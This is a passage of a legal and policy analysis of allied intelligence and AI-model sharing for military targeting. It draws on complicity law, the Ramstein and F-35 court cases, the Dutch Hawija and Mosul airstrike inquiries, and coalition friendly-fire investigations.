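A condition works best if it stays attached to the data, as NATO's "not for targeting" tag does. Canada's condition is harder to enforce. If the Coast Guard passes a boat's position to the military, Canada may be unable to find out whether the people planning a strike used it. B could require C to log every use of its footage and could stop supplying it after a breach, but by then somebody may have been killed.

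B could also limit its help to defence, for example by warning C of incoming missiles. Such warnings protect C's troops, and any civilians near them, with little risk of contributing to an unlawful attack. But a radar track that shows where a missile will land can also show where it came from, so B would have to send only the expected time and place of impact.

Renaming the product achieves less. Suppose B sends the warehouse's coordinates as a "point of interest" and leaves C to decide whether it is a target. The label is useful if it reminds C's officer that B has not verified the building. But if B knows that C bombs most of the points it receives, the label does little to protect B legally, because responsibility for assistance depends on what B contributed and knew.

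An assurance is a promise about C's own conduct, for instance that an officer will look at fresh imagery before every attack. In 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on when the country's foreign intelligence service may pass data to partners. According to *Consequences of the German Constitutional Court's Ruling on Germany's Foreign Intelligence Service*, a partner's commitment to human rights is normally enough, unless there is sufficient doubt that it respects them in practice. The more a supplier doubts a partner's conduct, therefore, the less it can rely on that partner's assurance.

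Milanovic explains how assurances affect responsibility. If the law requires B to be practically certain that C will act unlawfully, an effective assurance can leave B less than certain. If a substantial risk is enough, the assurance has to bring the risk below that level. In his view, though, asking for an assurance proves that B saw some risk. If the assurance fails, B may still have honestly expected it to work. But if no reasonable official could have expected that, a court may infer that the assurance was a sham.

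Nobody has settled how much risk may remain. Some Nottingham participants would have asked whether a reasonable state would go ahead after taking precautions, while others would have asked whether there were still substantial grounds for believing there was a real risk. If the need was urgent, B might pass the first test and fail the second. Governments have procedures for a related problem, intelligence that might lead to the torture of a prisoner. British policy refers the decision to a minister when a serious risk emerges, and New Zealand's intelligence inspector-general advises stopping if precautions leave a real risk of torture. A supplier of targeting data could adopt both rules.

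### Whether lives saved can justify sharing

The strongest reason for B to keep helping C is that C may carry on without the help and kill more civilians. Some help poses no legal dilemma. If B tells C that families are living in the warehouse, it helps C avoid an unlawful attack. The dilemma arises when the same footage improves C's aim overall but also contributes to some unlawful strikes.

Suppose C carries out 100 strikes a month and often skips the checks that the law requires. Ten of the strikes would unlawfully hit civilians without B's footage, but only four do with it. B's help prevents six unlawful strikes but contributes to the other four, and the rule on assistance concerns those four. If B withholds the footage, it is not responsible for assisting any of the ten.

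Milanovic discusses real cases of this problem. American and British officials shared intelligence with militias fighting the Islamic State, some of which might have tortured prisoners that the intelligence helped them capture. The two governments could also argue that their help to the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen reduced the number of violations. He finds little legal authority on whether the law of complicity allows such an argument. The European Court of Human Rights does not allow it in deportation cases, holding that the danger a person poses at home is irrelevant once they face a real risk of torture abroad. Canada's Supreme Court left room for deportation in exceptional circumstances, which it did not define.

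Milanovic would allow very little balancing where the violations are serious. A supplier could not weigh a direct risk that its help will contribute to war crimes against a speculative belief that cooperation will save more lives in the long run. It would also have to take every feasible precaution first. An emergency defence such as necessity might remain, but under very strict conditions. His main reason is that governments would otherwise use the exception so freely that the rule would no longer constrain them.

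That worry is justified, because the supplier usually has other reasons to continue and the numbers are easy to get wrong. If B's footage also lets C carry out 300 strikes a month, an unlawful rate of 4 per cent produces 12 unlawful strikes, two more than before B helped. A supplier that claims to save lives should therefore have to account for the number of strikes as well as the error rate. Still, the strict rule does harm when the number of strikes stays the same. B's best course is then to make C's checks a condition of further supply, which could prevent some of the four remaining unlawful strikes.

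### The drone relay at Ramstein

Courts seldom reach these questions, because people harmed by a strike struggle to get a case heard. In August 2012, an American drone strike in Yemen killed relatives of the bin Ali Jaber family. An American court declined to examine whether the strike was legal, treating this as a political question, according to ICRC's *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*. The family also sued Germany. American forces had told the German defence ministry in 2010 and 2011 that they were building a satellite relay station at Ramstein, their air base in south-west Germany, partly to control armed drones abroad. Germany had not objected. *No responsibility, no consequences*, by ECCHR, a legal organisation that supported the family, maintains that the United States could not control its drones over Yemen in real time without sending data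 through Ramstein.

The family lost in Cologne but partly won on appeal in Münster in 2019. The appeal court ordered the government to make sure that American use of the base for strikes in Yemen complied with international law. GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) reports that the judges had found important "factual indications" that earlier strikes did not comply. The Federal Administrative Court reversed the order in 2020, reasoning that Germany had already taken enough diplomatic steps.

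On 15 July 2025, the Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint but accepted that Germany can owe a duty to protect foreigners abroad from another state. Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, set out two conditions for this duty. First, the case must have a sufficient connection to German state authority, which requires a specific contribution of some weight. Second, there must be a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the rules of humanitarian or human rights law that protect life. Past violations can be evidence of this danger but do not prove it on their own. Claimants can also use findings by international courts and reports from human rights organisations. If the German government's view of the law is tenable, the judges must give it considerable weight.

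Frau and Brunner read the judgment as accepting the connection, because the relay station was central to the drone operations and permanent infrastructure on German soil. Press reports are less clear on this point. The claim failed on the second condition because the judges considered the American interpretation tenable, both on who may be attacked and on how much civilian harm is acceptable, and found that American practice stayed within it.

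The state that supplies the model could face a similar claim if it ran the model on its own territory. The relay was a standing service, so the family did not need to show that a German official had approved a particular strike. Proving systematic violations would be much harder. A model that labels every crowded shelter a weapons store has a systematic fault in the engineering sense, but C's attacks are not systematic violations if C is sometimes mistaken despite reasonable checks. The court's deference also protects a supplier whose ally interprets the law more permissively, as long as the ally's interpretation is tenable.

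In February 2026, the same court declined to hear a complaint against German licences for tank parts, brought by a man in Gaza whose wife and daughter had been killed in Israeli attacks. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026), by lawyers from ECCHR, which supported him, explains that the court denied him standing. It also criticises the judges for accepting diplomatic talks, humanitarian aid and Israeli assurances as safeguards without properly considering whether they had worked.

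### F-35 parts and the problem of a shared pool

The F-35 is an American-led fighter aircraft programme whose users, including Israel, draw on shared stocks of spare parts. Disputes over these parts reached courts in the Netherlands and England, and the claimants did much better in the Netherlands.

The Netherlands hosts one of three international hubs for F-35 parts supplied by the United States, according to NJB's *Dutch storage and supply of F-35 fighter jet parts*. A general licence from 2016 covered their export. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum challenged exports to Israel during the war in Gaza. On 12 February 2024, the appeal court in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35s to commit serious violations of humanitarian law, and ordered the exports to stop.

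The Supreme Court partly disagreed on 3 October 2025. *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël* explains that the court found nothing in the Arms Trade Treaty or the EU's common rules on arms exports that required the minister to reassess an open licence when circumstances changed. But a minister who chose to reassess one had to apply the treaty's criteria. The Dutch Supreme Court's (2025) summary of the judgment adds that the appeal court should not have assessed the "clear risk" itself. The minister had to do so within six weeks, and the exports stayed barred in the meantime. PAX's *Crucial victory* reports that the ban remained in place after the reassessment. The claimants lost the argument that judges could decide the risk for themselves, but they got the result they wanted because the minister had to reassess the licence under the treaty's criteria.

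In England, the government had already accepted that the risk existed. In September 2024, it suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, after concluding that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law. It made an exception for F-35 components that went into the shared pool and "could not be identified as destined for Israel" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, 2025). The Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq challenged the exception.

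The High Court refused permission for the case to proceed on 30 June 2025. It held that the minister had faced a "blunt choice" between keeping the exception and leaving the F-35 programme, according to Arab News' *Palestinian NGO cannot appeal UK court ruling over F-35 parts to Israel*. The claim also conflicted with the foreign act of state doctrine, under which English courts generally avoid judging whether another government's official acts are lawful. The court further found that the customary international law rules Al-Haq relied on were not part of English common law. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November. According to Middle East Eye, the judges left it to the government to decide whether national security outweighed its own assessment of Israel. GLAN, a group critical of the decision, stresses in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the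 court did not find the exception compatible with humanitarian law, only that it could not decide the question.

The pool also mattered in practice. The Dutch order could single out parts bound for Israel, whereas Britain said it could not stop those parts without disrupting supply to every other user. NATO's version of Maven could put a model state in Britain's position. If A adds its model to the shared system and later loses confidence in C, A may have to choose between continuing to help C and withdrawing the model from the whole alliance. A can avoid that choice by insisting from the start on separate access for each country and a record of which operations used the model. The partners might resent these terms, but adding them during a war would be far harder.

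### What a supplier knows about a running model

One of B's officials decides whether to send the report on the warehouse. But A decides only once to lend the model, and C may then run thousands of images through it, so A might never hear of the warehouse. Milanovic expects a supplier in a continuing relationship to make a new assessment for each new act of help, which is impossible if every label the model produces counts as a new act. A could instead treat each renewal, update, new region or new category of target as a new decision to assist, and also review its help on fixed dates and after any suspected mistake.

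What A can learn in between depends partly on where the model runs. On A's own servers, A can see the images and may see which labels C's staff accept. On C's or NATO's servers, A sees only what C or NATO sends back. C may have good reasons for keeping its operations secret, so A's lack of records does not prove wilful blindness. Refusing records that C offered would look much worse. The safest arrangement is for C to report totals that reveal no locations, including how many buildings the model flagged, how many of these C's staff rejected, how many C attacked and how many turned out to be civilian.

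Totals can show A that C's checks are inadequate, even if A doesn't know which buildings C hit by mistake. In the invented town of 1,000 buildings, 12 rejections out of 67 flags were far too few. If C reported those figures, and that it attacked most of the remaining 55 buildings without gathering more evidence, A could not easily justify leaving the model running. Before acting on the report, A would have to check its assumption about how common weapons stores are in the area, since the calculation depends on it.

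C's totals also depend on C looking for its own mistakes, since a state that never investigates will report none. A could therefore ask for a joint check of 30 strikes chosen at random each month. If one strike in ten hits the wrong building, the chance of finding at least one such strike is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If the rate is one in fifty, the chance is only about 45 per cent, so a month with no errors found would prove little.

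If the checks reveal a problem, A needs a practical way to stop. It can immediately switch off a model on its own servers. If C holds a copy, A may only be able to withhold updates, unless the two agreed in advance on a way to disable it. Similarly, B cannot take back footage it has already supplied, but what B knew at the time will still matter if C uses the footage later.

Switching everything off may be a mistake if the model also looks for civilians near a target. A could disable the labels that suggest targets and keep the civilian warnings running while C improves its checks. If A has to turn off the warnings too, the officer's screen must show this. Otherwise, an officer who sees no warning beside the warehouse may conclude that nobody is inside.

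## Approving a strike on an ally's intelligence

C's officer has to decide whether the help from A and B is good enough to justify an attack. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, both the people who plan an attack and those who decide to carry it out must verify the target. In a coalition, these two groups may serve different countries. For example, American staff might build the target file, and a Dutch officer might decide whether Dutch aircraft will act on it. Because the duty binds both, the Dutch officer cannot simply assume that the Americans have verified the target.

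### How far an officer may trust a partner

Defensiestaf's *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), an inquiry by the Dutch defence staff into a 2016 air strike, argues that a coalition could not function if every member ran its own targeting process, and that no member can verify all the intelligence it receives. Partners therefore start by assuming that shared information is correct. But the inquiry holds that an officer must still judge for each target whether the information is recent enough, even if it meets the coalition's general standard.

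That is a workable starting point if officers know when to stop trusting an ally. C's officer should ask for more information if the situation has probably changed since the intelligence was collected, if the file contains a warning that nobody has answered, or if B will not explain how it reached its conclusion. The officer has to rely on B for some things, such as whether an informant has been truthful before, but C can check others itself, including the date of the latest picture, what stands next to the building and what C's own bombs would do there.

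It is harder to decide whether a country with few analysts has a lighter duty. A country only has to take feasible precautions, and an officer working alone can check less than one with a team. But the government decided months earlier how many people to send. If it could have sent an analyst and a lawyer, their absence is a poor excuse for failing to check. The Dutch experience in Iraq is the best-documented test of this argument.

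### The bomb factory at Hawija

The Netherlands joined the American-led air war against Islamic State in October 2014, about a month after President Obama called for a coalition. It sent six F-16s and up to 250 personnel to Jordan. In a letter to parliament, the defence minister admitted that the Dutch began flying before filling all the posts they needed in the targeting process (Ministerie van Defensie, *Brief van de Minister van Defensie*, 2025). They depended on intelligence from the United States and the other members of the Five Eyes alliance: Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

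In December 2014, coalition staff began work on targeting a factory in the northern Iraqi town of Hawija, where Islamic State built car bombs. According to United States Army Central's investigation, *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015), part of the evidence was that the site had drive-through warehouses, which American bomb specialists considered typical of such factories. The CIA agreed, based on four human sources, that Islamic State probably used the site. It added that an attack could cause collateral damage because a residential neighbourhood was next door.

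On 28 May 2015, a working group cleared the target for further development. A coordination board validated it at 3 p.m. the next day. At 6 p.m., the coalition's commander approved the strike at a separate board and ordered staff to speed it up. Two senior air officers approved the strike on 31 May. The target file classified the factory as having no civilian use. According to the approval briefing, destroying it would "moderately degrade" Islamic State's ability to build car bombs for its operations in the Tigris valley.

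The standard method for estimating collateral damage did not count secondary explosions, in which a bomb sets off whatever is stored at the target. According to the American manual, such damage "cannot be consistently measured or predicted", and commanders should keep the extra risk in mind. This omission matters little for most buildings, but secondary explosions were the main danger in striking a bomb factory. The Dutch ministry says both the coalition and the Netherlands knew the site held explosives that might detonate, but they did not know how many.

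The Dutch red card holders asked the Americans to move the attack from nine in the evening to just before midnight, when they expected fewer people in the streets. Two Dutch F-16s bombed the factory around midnight on 2 June, and the explosives inside went off. American analysts counted 111 destroyed buildings around the target and 25 more in a residential area about 150 metres to the north. At least 70 civilians died. Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands* quotes an interview with a survivor, who said, "We were sleeping in the yard of the house". Striking later was a reasonable way to protect passers-by from the bombs themselves, but it could do little to protect people sleeping within reach of a much larger explosion.

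### Two inquiries, two questions

The American investigating officer reported in August 2015 that the strike had probably killed civilians but that the coalition had "properly conducted" it under the laws of war. The officer found that the factory was a lawful target, that staff had followed their procedures, and that the second explosion was exceptionally large. The officer compared the strike with attacks on 13 other bomb-making sites, and the damage from those attacks gave no reason to expect an explosion of this size.

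That comparison is weaker than it looks, because some of the 13 attacks came after Hawija and the commander could not have taken them into account. Thirteen attacks are also too few to rule out a serious risk. If striking one bomb factory in ten would devastate its surroundings, there would still be about a 25 per cent chance (0.9¹³) of 13 attacks passing without such a disaster. The sites may also have held very different amounts of explosives. A commander who knew about the houses could reasonably have judged a disaster unlikely, but had little basis for leaving the possibility out of the estimate. The investigating officer seems to have partly accepted this, because the report advises staff to assume in future that attacks on such sites will cause secondary explosions to some degree.

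The Dutch government later set up the independent Sorgdrager commission, named after its chair. Its report (Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija, 2025) examines how the strike came to kill civilians and what the Netherlands should learn from it, but leaves the question of lawfulness to the courts. The commission found that the intelligence services had missed the large quantity of explosives and that the coalition's commander had knowingly taken a risk. The Dutch had relied entirely on American intelligence, which their team at the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar could hardly assess independently. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike and Lays Out* (2025) reports that they had no means of verifying it and no military lawyer present to advise the red card holder. They had written doctrine in late 2014 to deal with this dependence on American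 intelligence, but it had changed nothing in practice.

The two reports contradict each other less than their tone suggests. The American officer mostly checked whether the strike followed the coalition's own procedures, which left secondary explosions out of the estimate. The commission examined whether anyone on the Dutch side could have noticed the omission. It concluded that a properly staffed team could have assessed the intelligence and the choice of weapons more carefully. The ministry replies that the commission did not find that a more careful assessment would have changed the outcome.

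That is fair, but a lawyer or analyst who saw both the CIA's comment and the manual's warning would have had good reason to ask how much explosive was at the target and whether the houses would survive if all of it went off. On learning that nobody knew, the Dutch could have refused the target or asked for more surveillance before accepting it. The ministry improved the staffing in Qatar from July 2015, within weeks of the strike, so it is hard to argue that it could not have done so earlier.

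### What the Dutch government told its public

The Dutch detachment's commander called the ministry within hours of the strike to report that civilians might have died. But in the official after-action report, he answered "no" when asked about suspected civilian casualties because, according to Just Security, he had seen no "hard evidence". As a result, the procedures that a "yes" would have started did not begin.

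The Sorgdrager commission held that the commander should have reported the suspicion. A separate inquiry by three outside experts cleared him in December 2025, according to the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026). The experts read more than 500 after-action reports from the period and found that only one recorded a suspicion of civilian casualties. Commanders had consistently reported only what they or a partner had observed. This reflects badly on the reporting system, because a form that asks about suspicions is of little use if officers answer it only when they are certain.

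The Dutch government gave parliament incomplete and incorrect information for years. The public did not learn that Dutch aircraft had bombed Hawija until the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed it in October 2019.

A Dutch F-16 filmed the damage the morning after the attack, but the ministry told the commission that someone had recorded over the video. In March 2025, two months after the commission reported, the ministry found the footage in its archives. The commission watched it on 31 March, according to Ministerie van Defensie's *Reactie Commissie Sorgdrager F-16 videobeelden Hawija* (2025), and later reopened its investigation. In an addendum delivered on 26 January 2026, it concluded that officials who saw a compilation of the footage on 9 June 2015, including the defence minister, must have realised that civilian deaths were extremely likely. It also accused the ministry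 of obstructing parliamentary scrutiny to an unacceptable degree. Another commission, under Harm Brouwer, found no sign that anyone had deliberately hidden the video. Brouwer blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor archiving, and noted that American drone footage had shown the damage better.

The cabinet apologised in March 2025 for the deaths and destruction but maintained that the attack was lawful. In January 2026, the defence minister repeated the apology in Hawija to about 100 residents. The Netherlands had by then spent €4.4 million on two projects there, which cleared rubble and repaired infrastructure for farming and industry. It has promised about €10 million more for community projects but has refused to pay individuals. The ministry says it is almost impossible to establish who suffered what damage so many years later. In a 2026 debate (Tweede Kamer, *Addendum op het rapport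 van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*), several members of parliament replied that a compensation office and an Iraqi foundation hold such records and that the ministry had never asked for them.

Survivors and relatives are also suing the Dutch state in The Hague. They argue that it failed to properly assess and limit the danger to civilians, and that the expected harm was disproportionate. In January 2024, the district court ordered the government to provide information supporting its claim that the Dutch military could not have known the bombing would hit civilians. Several speakers in the 2026 debate said the case was still under way. If the judges reach the question of what the military could have known, they may have to decide whether that includes facts a better-staffed team would have asked about.

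### Two buildings at Mosul University

A Dutch strike on Mosul University went wrong in March 2016, even though the Dutch by then had a lawyer and a deputy red card holder at the headquarters in Qatar. On 22 March, Dutch F-16s bombed one of two adjoining university buildings, and another coalition member attacked the other the same day. The target file described the buildings as a single Islamic State headquarters with guarded entrances and no civilian use. Analysts had considered three mosques, a stadium and a school nearby and estimated that the strike would cause no civilian harm.

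The building the Dutch bombed was actually a block of flats for university staff. Most of the residents had left, and the rest fled after nearby air strikes on 19 March. Two families slept at relatives' homes because the bombs usually fell at night. They came back by day to clear broken glass and move their belongings. The Dutch bombs landed around noon and killed seven people: two men, four women and a three-year-old child.

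The intelligence dated from 1 February, seven weeks before the attack. That was within the coalition's time limit, which remains secret. Defensiestaf therefore found that Dutch personnel had followed the procedures and did not blame the red card holder, who had consulted intelligence staff, liaison officers and the lawyer. But it criticised the use of one time limit for every kind of target. Unlike a missile launcher, which is military by nature, a university building is a target only while fighters are using it. The inquiry concluded that the Netherlands should have considered this earlier and perhaps set its own limits.

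A single limit on the age of intelligence is a bad idea because some targets change use faster than others. Suppose that 3 per cent of the buildings that fighters have taken over change use each week. A description that was correct at the start then has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong after one week and a 19 per cent chance after seven (1 − 0.97⁷). For a bunker built for war, the risk might barely rise in that time.

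Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* identifies the seven-week gap as the main flaw. The gap was serious, but the Dutch findings suggest an earlier mistake, which was to treat two buildings as one complex. A wall very probably separated them, and only one stood inside the university grounds. Islamic State may have had its headquarters in that one. The other building, the Dutch target, had probably housed fighters' families for short periods, but the inquiry concluded that it was probably never a headquarters. If analysts had looked again in March and still made that mistake, activity in the first building could have seemed to confirm the description of the Dutch target. The inquiry could not establish that newer intelligence would have led to a different decision.

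The lawyer missed the mistake because the lawyer read the same file as everyone else. The red card holder, the liaison officers and the intelligence staff all found the file complete and consistent with earlier targets. As with the Belgrade embassy, reviewers could not tell from the file that its description of the building was wrong.

The checks after the strike did not reveal the mistake either. The pilots saw no collateral damage, and the coalition's assessment the next day also found none. Both checks were for damage outside the target, but the victims were inside it. Just Security cites an American review of 21 cases in which investigators on the ground found civilian casualties. Assessments based on aerial video had missed the casualties in 19 of those cases.

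In 2017 the monitoring group Airwars reported possible civilian deaths to US Central Command, which judged the report "non credible" and did not tell the Dutch. The ministry first heard of the allegation through Dutch journalists in 2023. Its investigators travelled to Iraq, interviewed relatives and witnesses, and collected death certificates and photographs. They sent their findings to Central Command, which replied in September 2025 that it was still "more likely than not that civilian casualties did not result". The other country that had bombed the site said its video was too poor to show the damage and could be shared only through a formal request for legal assistance.

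The Netherlands now accepts that its aircraft killed seven civilians, although the government whose headquarters directed the campaign maintains that this probably did not happen. On 25 March 2026, the ministry sent its findings to the families with an apology and an offer of compensation, according to the families' lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira. The Dutch investigators' evidence is much stronger because it includes eyewitness accounts and documents about the dead.

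### A minimum set of national checks

Just Security proposes that every country at least have staff who can verify the intelligence it receives and a legal adviser available to the person who decides. The Mosul case suggests that this is necessary but not enough, because the staff must also know what to ask. The table lists eight checks that the two cases support and how C could apply them when a recommendation comes from an AI system.

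| Check | What Hawija or Mosul adds | With an AI recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| C's own lawyer and analyst can read the file | The red card holder had no lawyer present for Hawija | They can also see the model's test results and question a named person about its output |
| The information is recent enough for this kind of target | The Mosul file was seven weeks old | C checks the date of the newest image the model used, not the date of the recommendation |
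| The target's outline is correct | Two buildings in Mosul became one headquarters | C compares the box on the screen with a map and with the entrances on the ground |
| Evidence supports the partner's conclusion | Everyone in Mosul relied on one file | At least one piece of evidence did not pass through the model |
| Somebody has answered every warning | The CIA mentioned the houses in Hawija | The officer can open comments and reports that the summary left out |
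| C knows what the damage estimate omits | The method ignored secondary explosions | C works out the harm if the label is right and if it is wrong |
| A named officer says yes | A red card could only stop a strike | The system never treats silence as approval |
| C will hear about any reported harm | Central Command did not pass on the Airwars report | C also hears if anyone later corrects the label |

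Most of these checks only require C to ask a question and read the answer, and none requires it to have its own satellites. They suit planned attacks best. Staff had months to examine the factory in Hawija, and the building in Mosul was on a target list for weeks. If C's troops are under fire, its officer may have only minutes and will have to take more on trust, but can still ask when someone last looked at the building and whether anyone is watching it now.

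### Checking the warehouse

In the warehouse case, the file reaches C's officer with A's label, "weapons store", and a recommendation dated that morning. C's analyst opens the image behind the label and finds it is three weeks old. The image's age is easy to overlook because software can reprocess an old image every day and produce a new recommendation each time. The people who built the Mosul file at least recorded when their information ended, so a careful reader could see how old it was.

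The analyst then looks for evidence that does not depend on the model. The target file includes an intelligence summary that also calls the building a weapons store, but its writer had already seen the model's label, so the summary adds little evidence. C's officer asks B for another drone flight, and the new pictures show washing lines and children in the yard.

Suppose instead that no drone is available and the officer turns to the damage estimate, which predicts no civilian deaths. If the label is right, the building is full of munitions and could explode like the factory in Hawija, so the estimate may be far too low for the neighbouring houses. If the label is wrong, there may be people inside who are not included in the estimate. The estimate is reliable only if the building holds weapons, the weapons do not explode and nobody is nearby, so the officer has good reason to wait.

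The officer also needs someone who can answer questions about the target. In Iraq, a red card holder who was unsure about a target could ask the people who had developed it. A model cannot answer in the same way, and a language model may give a fluent explanation that does not match how it produced the result. A named analyst from A or the coalition should therefore adopt each recommendation before it reaches C and answer for the evidence behind it. C could then rely on that analyst much as it relies on any other partner. If nobody will adopt the recommendation, C should use it only as a suggestion about where to look.

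These checks limit how many strikes C can approve. If a team needs 30 minutes for each target, it can examine 48 a day working around the clock. At 300 targets a day, C would need seven teams, or would have to leave most of the list to others. C should choose between these options before the operation, because an officer who falls behind during the fighting will be tempted to rush the checks. An AI system can help by gathering dates, comments and maps in one place, but it should not decide whether the answers are satisfactory, since its own label is one of the things C is checking.

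### The Dutch reforms

The Netherlands has replaced the red card holder with a National Approval Authority, an officer who must give permission for every strike. The ministry explains that a red card could only stop an attack, whereas Dutch aircraft now need explicit approval. A strike therefore no longer goes ahead by default if nobody has time to look at the target. The Dutch first used this arrangement in 2018, during their second deployment against Islamic State. For relevant future missions, the officer's team must include at least legal and intelligence expertise, and the ministry wants to place the team where the information arrives and the decisions are made. Targeting specialists at home can help the team assess a partner's intelligence.

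The Dutch Ministry of Defence has also promised to be more open with parliament. Before a mission likely to involve air strikes, the government will explain how far it depends on partners' intelligence and what risks this creates, so that members of parliament can object before the first strike. In 2014 the government left them with the impression that joining the coalition would give the Netherlands access to classified information. The government will also tell parliament within a week if it opens an inquiry into possible civilian casualties.

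The ministry wants a letter of intent with the countries that often fight alongside the Netherlands. It would list the subjects on which they want agreements before an operation, such as sharing intelligence, exchanging information about civilians in the area, handling reports of harm and considering payments. The Mosul inquiry also demands that the Netherlands decide at the start of each operation how old intelligence may be for different kinds of target. It further demands that partners tell the Netherlands about every report of civilian harm from a Dutch strike, even if they do not believe the report. If that rule had applied in 2017, the Dutch could have started their investigation six years earlier.

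A letter of intent records what partners hope to agree but does not bind them to it. The Dutch plan grew out of cooperation with the Pentagon, whose 2022 action plan on civilian harm was one of its models. Just Security reports that the United States has since removed many of the institutions and teams responsible for that work. The United States, whose intelligence the Dutch need most, may therefore be the ally least interested in signing. Asking is still useful, because if a partner will not promise to pass on reports of civilian deaths, the Dutch government will know this before it sends its aircraft and can tell parliament.

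### Whether small countries can do more than trust

The main objection to national checks is that small countries will always depend on larger ones for intelligence. The Dutch cabinet accepts the commission's criticism but says that the Netherlands could never collect as much intelligence as the Five Eyes countries, or build up its own sources wherever a war breaks out. Partners also keep their methods and sources secret, so more Dutch staff in Qatar would still have seen only part of the evidence. On this view, a country that insists on verifying all the intelligence itself will be unable to take part in coalition operations.

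The objection is right about collecting intelligence but weaker about judging it. An ally doesn't need a satellite to notice that a file is seven weeks old or that a damage estimate for a bomb factory leaves out the explosives inside. The Dutch have since decided to spend more on drones, satellites and military intelligence, which will help, but a few experienced people in the right headquarters cost far less. Several small allies could share an analysis team and still leave the final decision to each country's own officer.

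Some mistakes would get through anyway. Nobody in Qatar is likely to have spotted the wall in Mosul from the target file. Shadows hid it so well on the satellite images that investigators who knew where to look still needed photographs from the ground to confirm it. A small country can respond to that kind of uncertainty by accepting military installations as targets on a partner's word but refusing city buildings that are targets only because of their current use, unless someone has seen them within the past few days.

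If the small country refuses a target, the coalition may hand the strike to a less careful member, which would leave the people in the building no safer. The small country may also lose influence and, eventually, access to intelligence. But in the Iraq campaign, questions from a red card holder could lead the coalition to collect more intelligence, after which a country could still accept the target. If C's question about the warehouse leads B to send its drone back for another look, the children in the yard benefit whichever country would have dropped the bomb.

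## Investigating a mistake across national lines

After the Mosul strike, the Netherlands and the United States investigated the same seven reported deaths, and they still disagree about whether those deaths happened. An inquiry into the warehouse strike would involve a third government, and each government would hold evidence that the other two lack. The three would have to agree on who investigates, what each hands over, what caused the strike and whether anyone should be punished.

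Friendly fire, an attack that mistakenly hits one's own or allied forces, is a good place to begin because the victims' government wants an explanation and, unlike the families in the warehouse, can demand one from an ally.

### A silent transponder

During the Iraq war in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) recounts that inquiries found failures on all sides. The Tornado's transponder had not identified the aircraft as friendly. The American crew apparently lacked enough training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake.

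Military aircraft use a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Equipment on the ground or in another aircraft sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder returns the right code. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, but its transponder may be broken or the receiver may have missed the reply. Suppose a battery tracks 200 aircraft in a week, of which 190 are friendly and 10 hostile, and 5 per cent of the friendly transponders fail. On average, 9.5 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones will be silent, so a crew that treats silence as proof that an aircraft is hostile will be wrong about 49 per cent of the time.

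Britain was best placed to examine the Tornado's transponder, and the United States was best placed to examine the battery and question its crew. An inquiry by either country alone could have reached an accurate but incomplete finding, with Britain blaming the battery crew's training or the United States blaming the transponder.

The Patriot's software is also meant to recognise American and allied aircraft so that crews do not target them. Another Patriot shot down a US Navy jet that year and killed its pilot. Two such losses in one war make it harder to blame either on one crew's lapse. An inquiry therefore has to examine how the system classifies aircraft and what its designers told crews about its errors. In a coalition, those designers may work for another country. An inquiry into the warehouse strike would have to question A's engineers as well as C's officer.

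### Three American jets over Kuwait

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E strike fighters over Kuwait. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely. Janes reported that the Kuwaiti defence ministry initially said only that "several" US military aircraft had crashed and that their crews were safe. In a statement the same day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command (CENTCOM) blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM thanked Kuwait for its help and described the cause as "under investigation".

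"Air defences" could mean a missile battery or a fighter. Some early accounts blamed a Patriot. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by The EurAsian Times (2026), then reported that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a similar account from its own sources, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Air Data News adds that Kuwaiti F/A-18s were in the air to defend against drones, and that CENTCOM declined to comment on the reports. Footage that appeared a few days later seems to show a fighter attacking an F-15E at close range with a heat-seeking missile. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), TWZ considers the footage genuine but says it could not confirm this.

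If a Patriot had fired, investigators would start with how its software classified the three jets. A pilot close enough to see an F-15E might have recognised it without software, so investigators would ask what he could see, what his controllers had told him and whether anyone had warned him that American jets were nearby.

New Lines asks whether all three F-15Es failed to send the IFF signal or the Kuwaiti side failed to receive it. If each transponder independently had a 5 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail once in 8,000 times (0.05³), so a shared cause is much more plausible than three unrelated breakdowns. All three jets might have carried the wrong codes, the Kuwaiti receiver might have been faulty, or the Kuwaiti pilot might have fired without checking. The American air force can look up the codes it loaded, but only Kuwait can produce the Hornet, its pilot and the controllers'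 recordings, so neither country can rule out the other's failure from its own records.

The United States also built the Hornet and the Patriot and trains Kuwaiti forces to use its weapons. It was both the injured party and the supplier, so it had reasons to press Kuwait for answers and reasons to avoid some questions about the equipment and training. State A would face the same conflict of interest if C's aircraft bombed A's troops on a recommendation from A's model.

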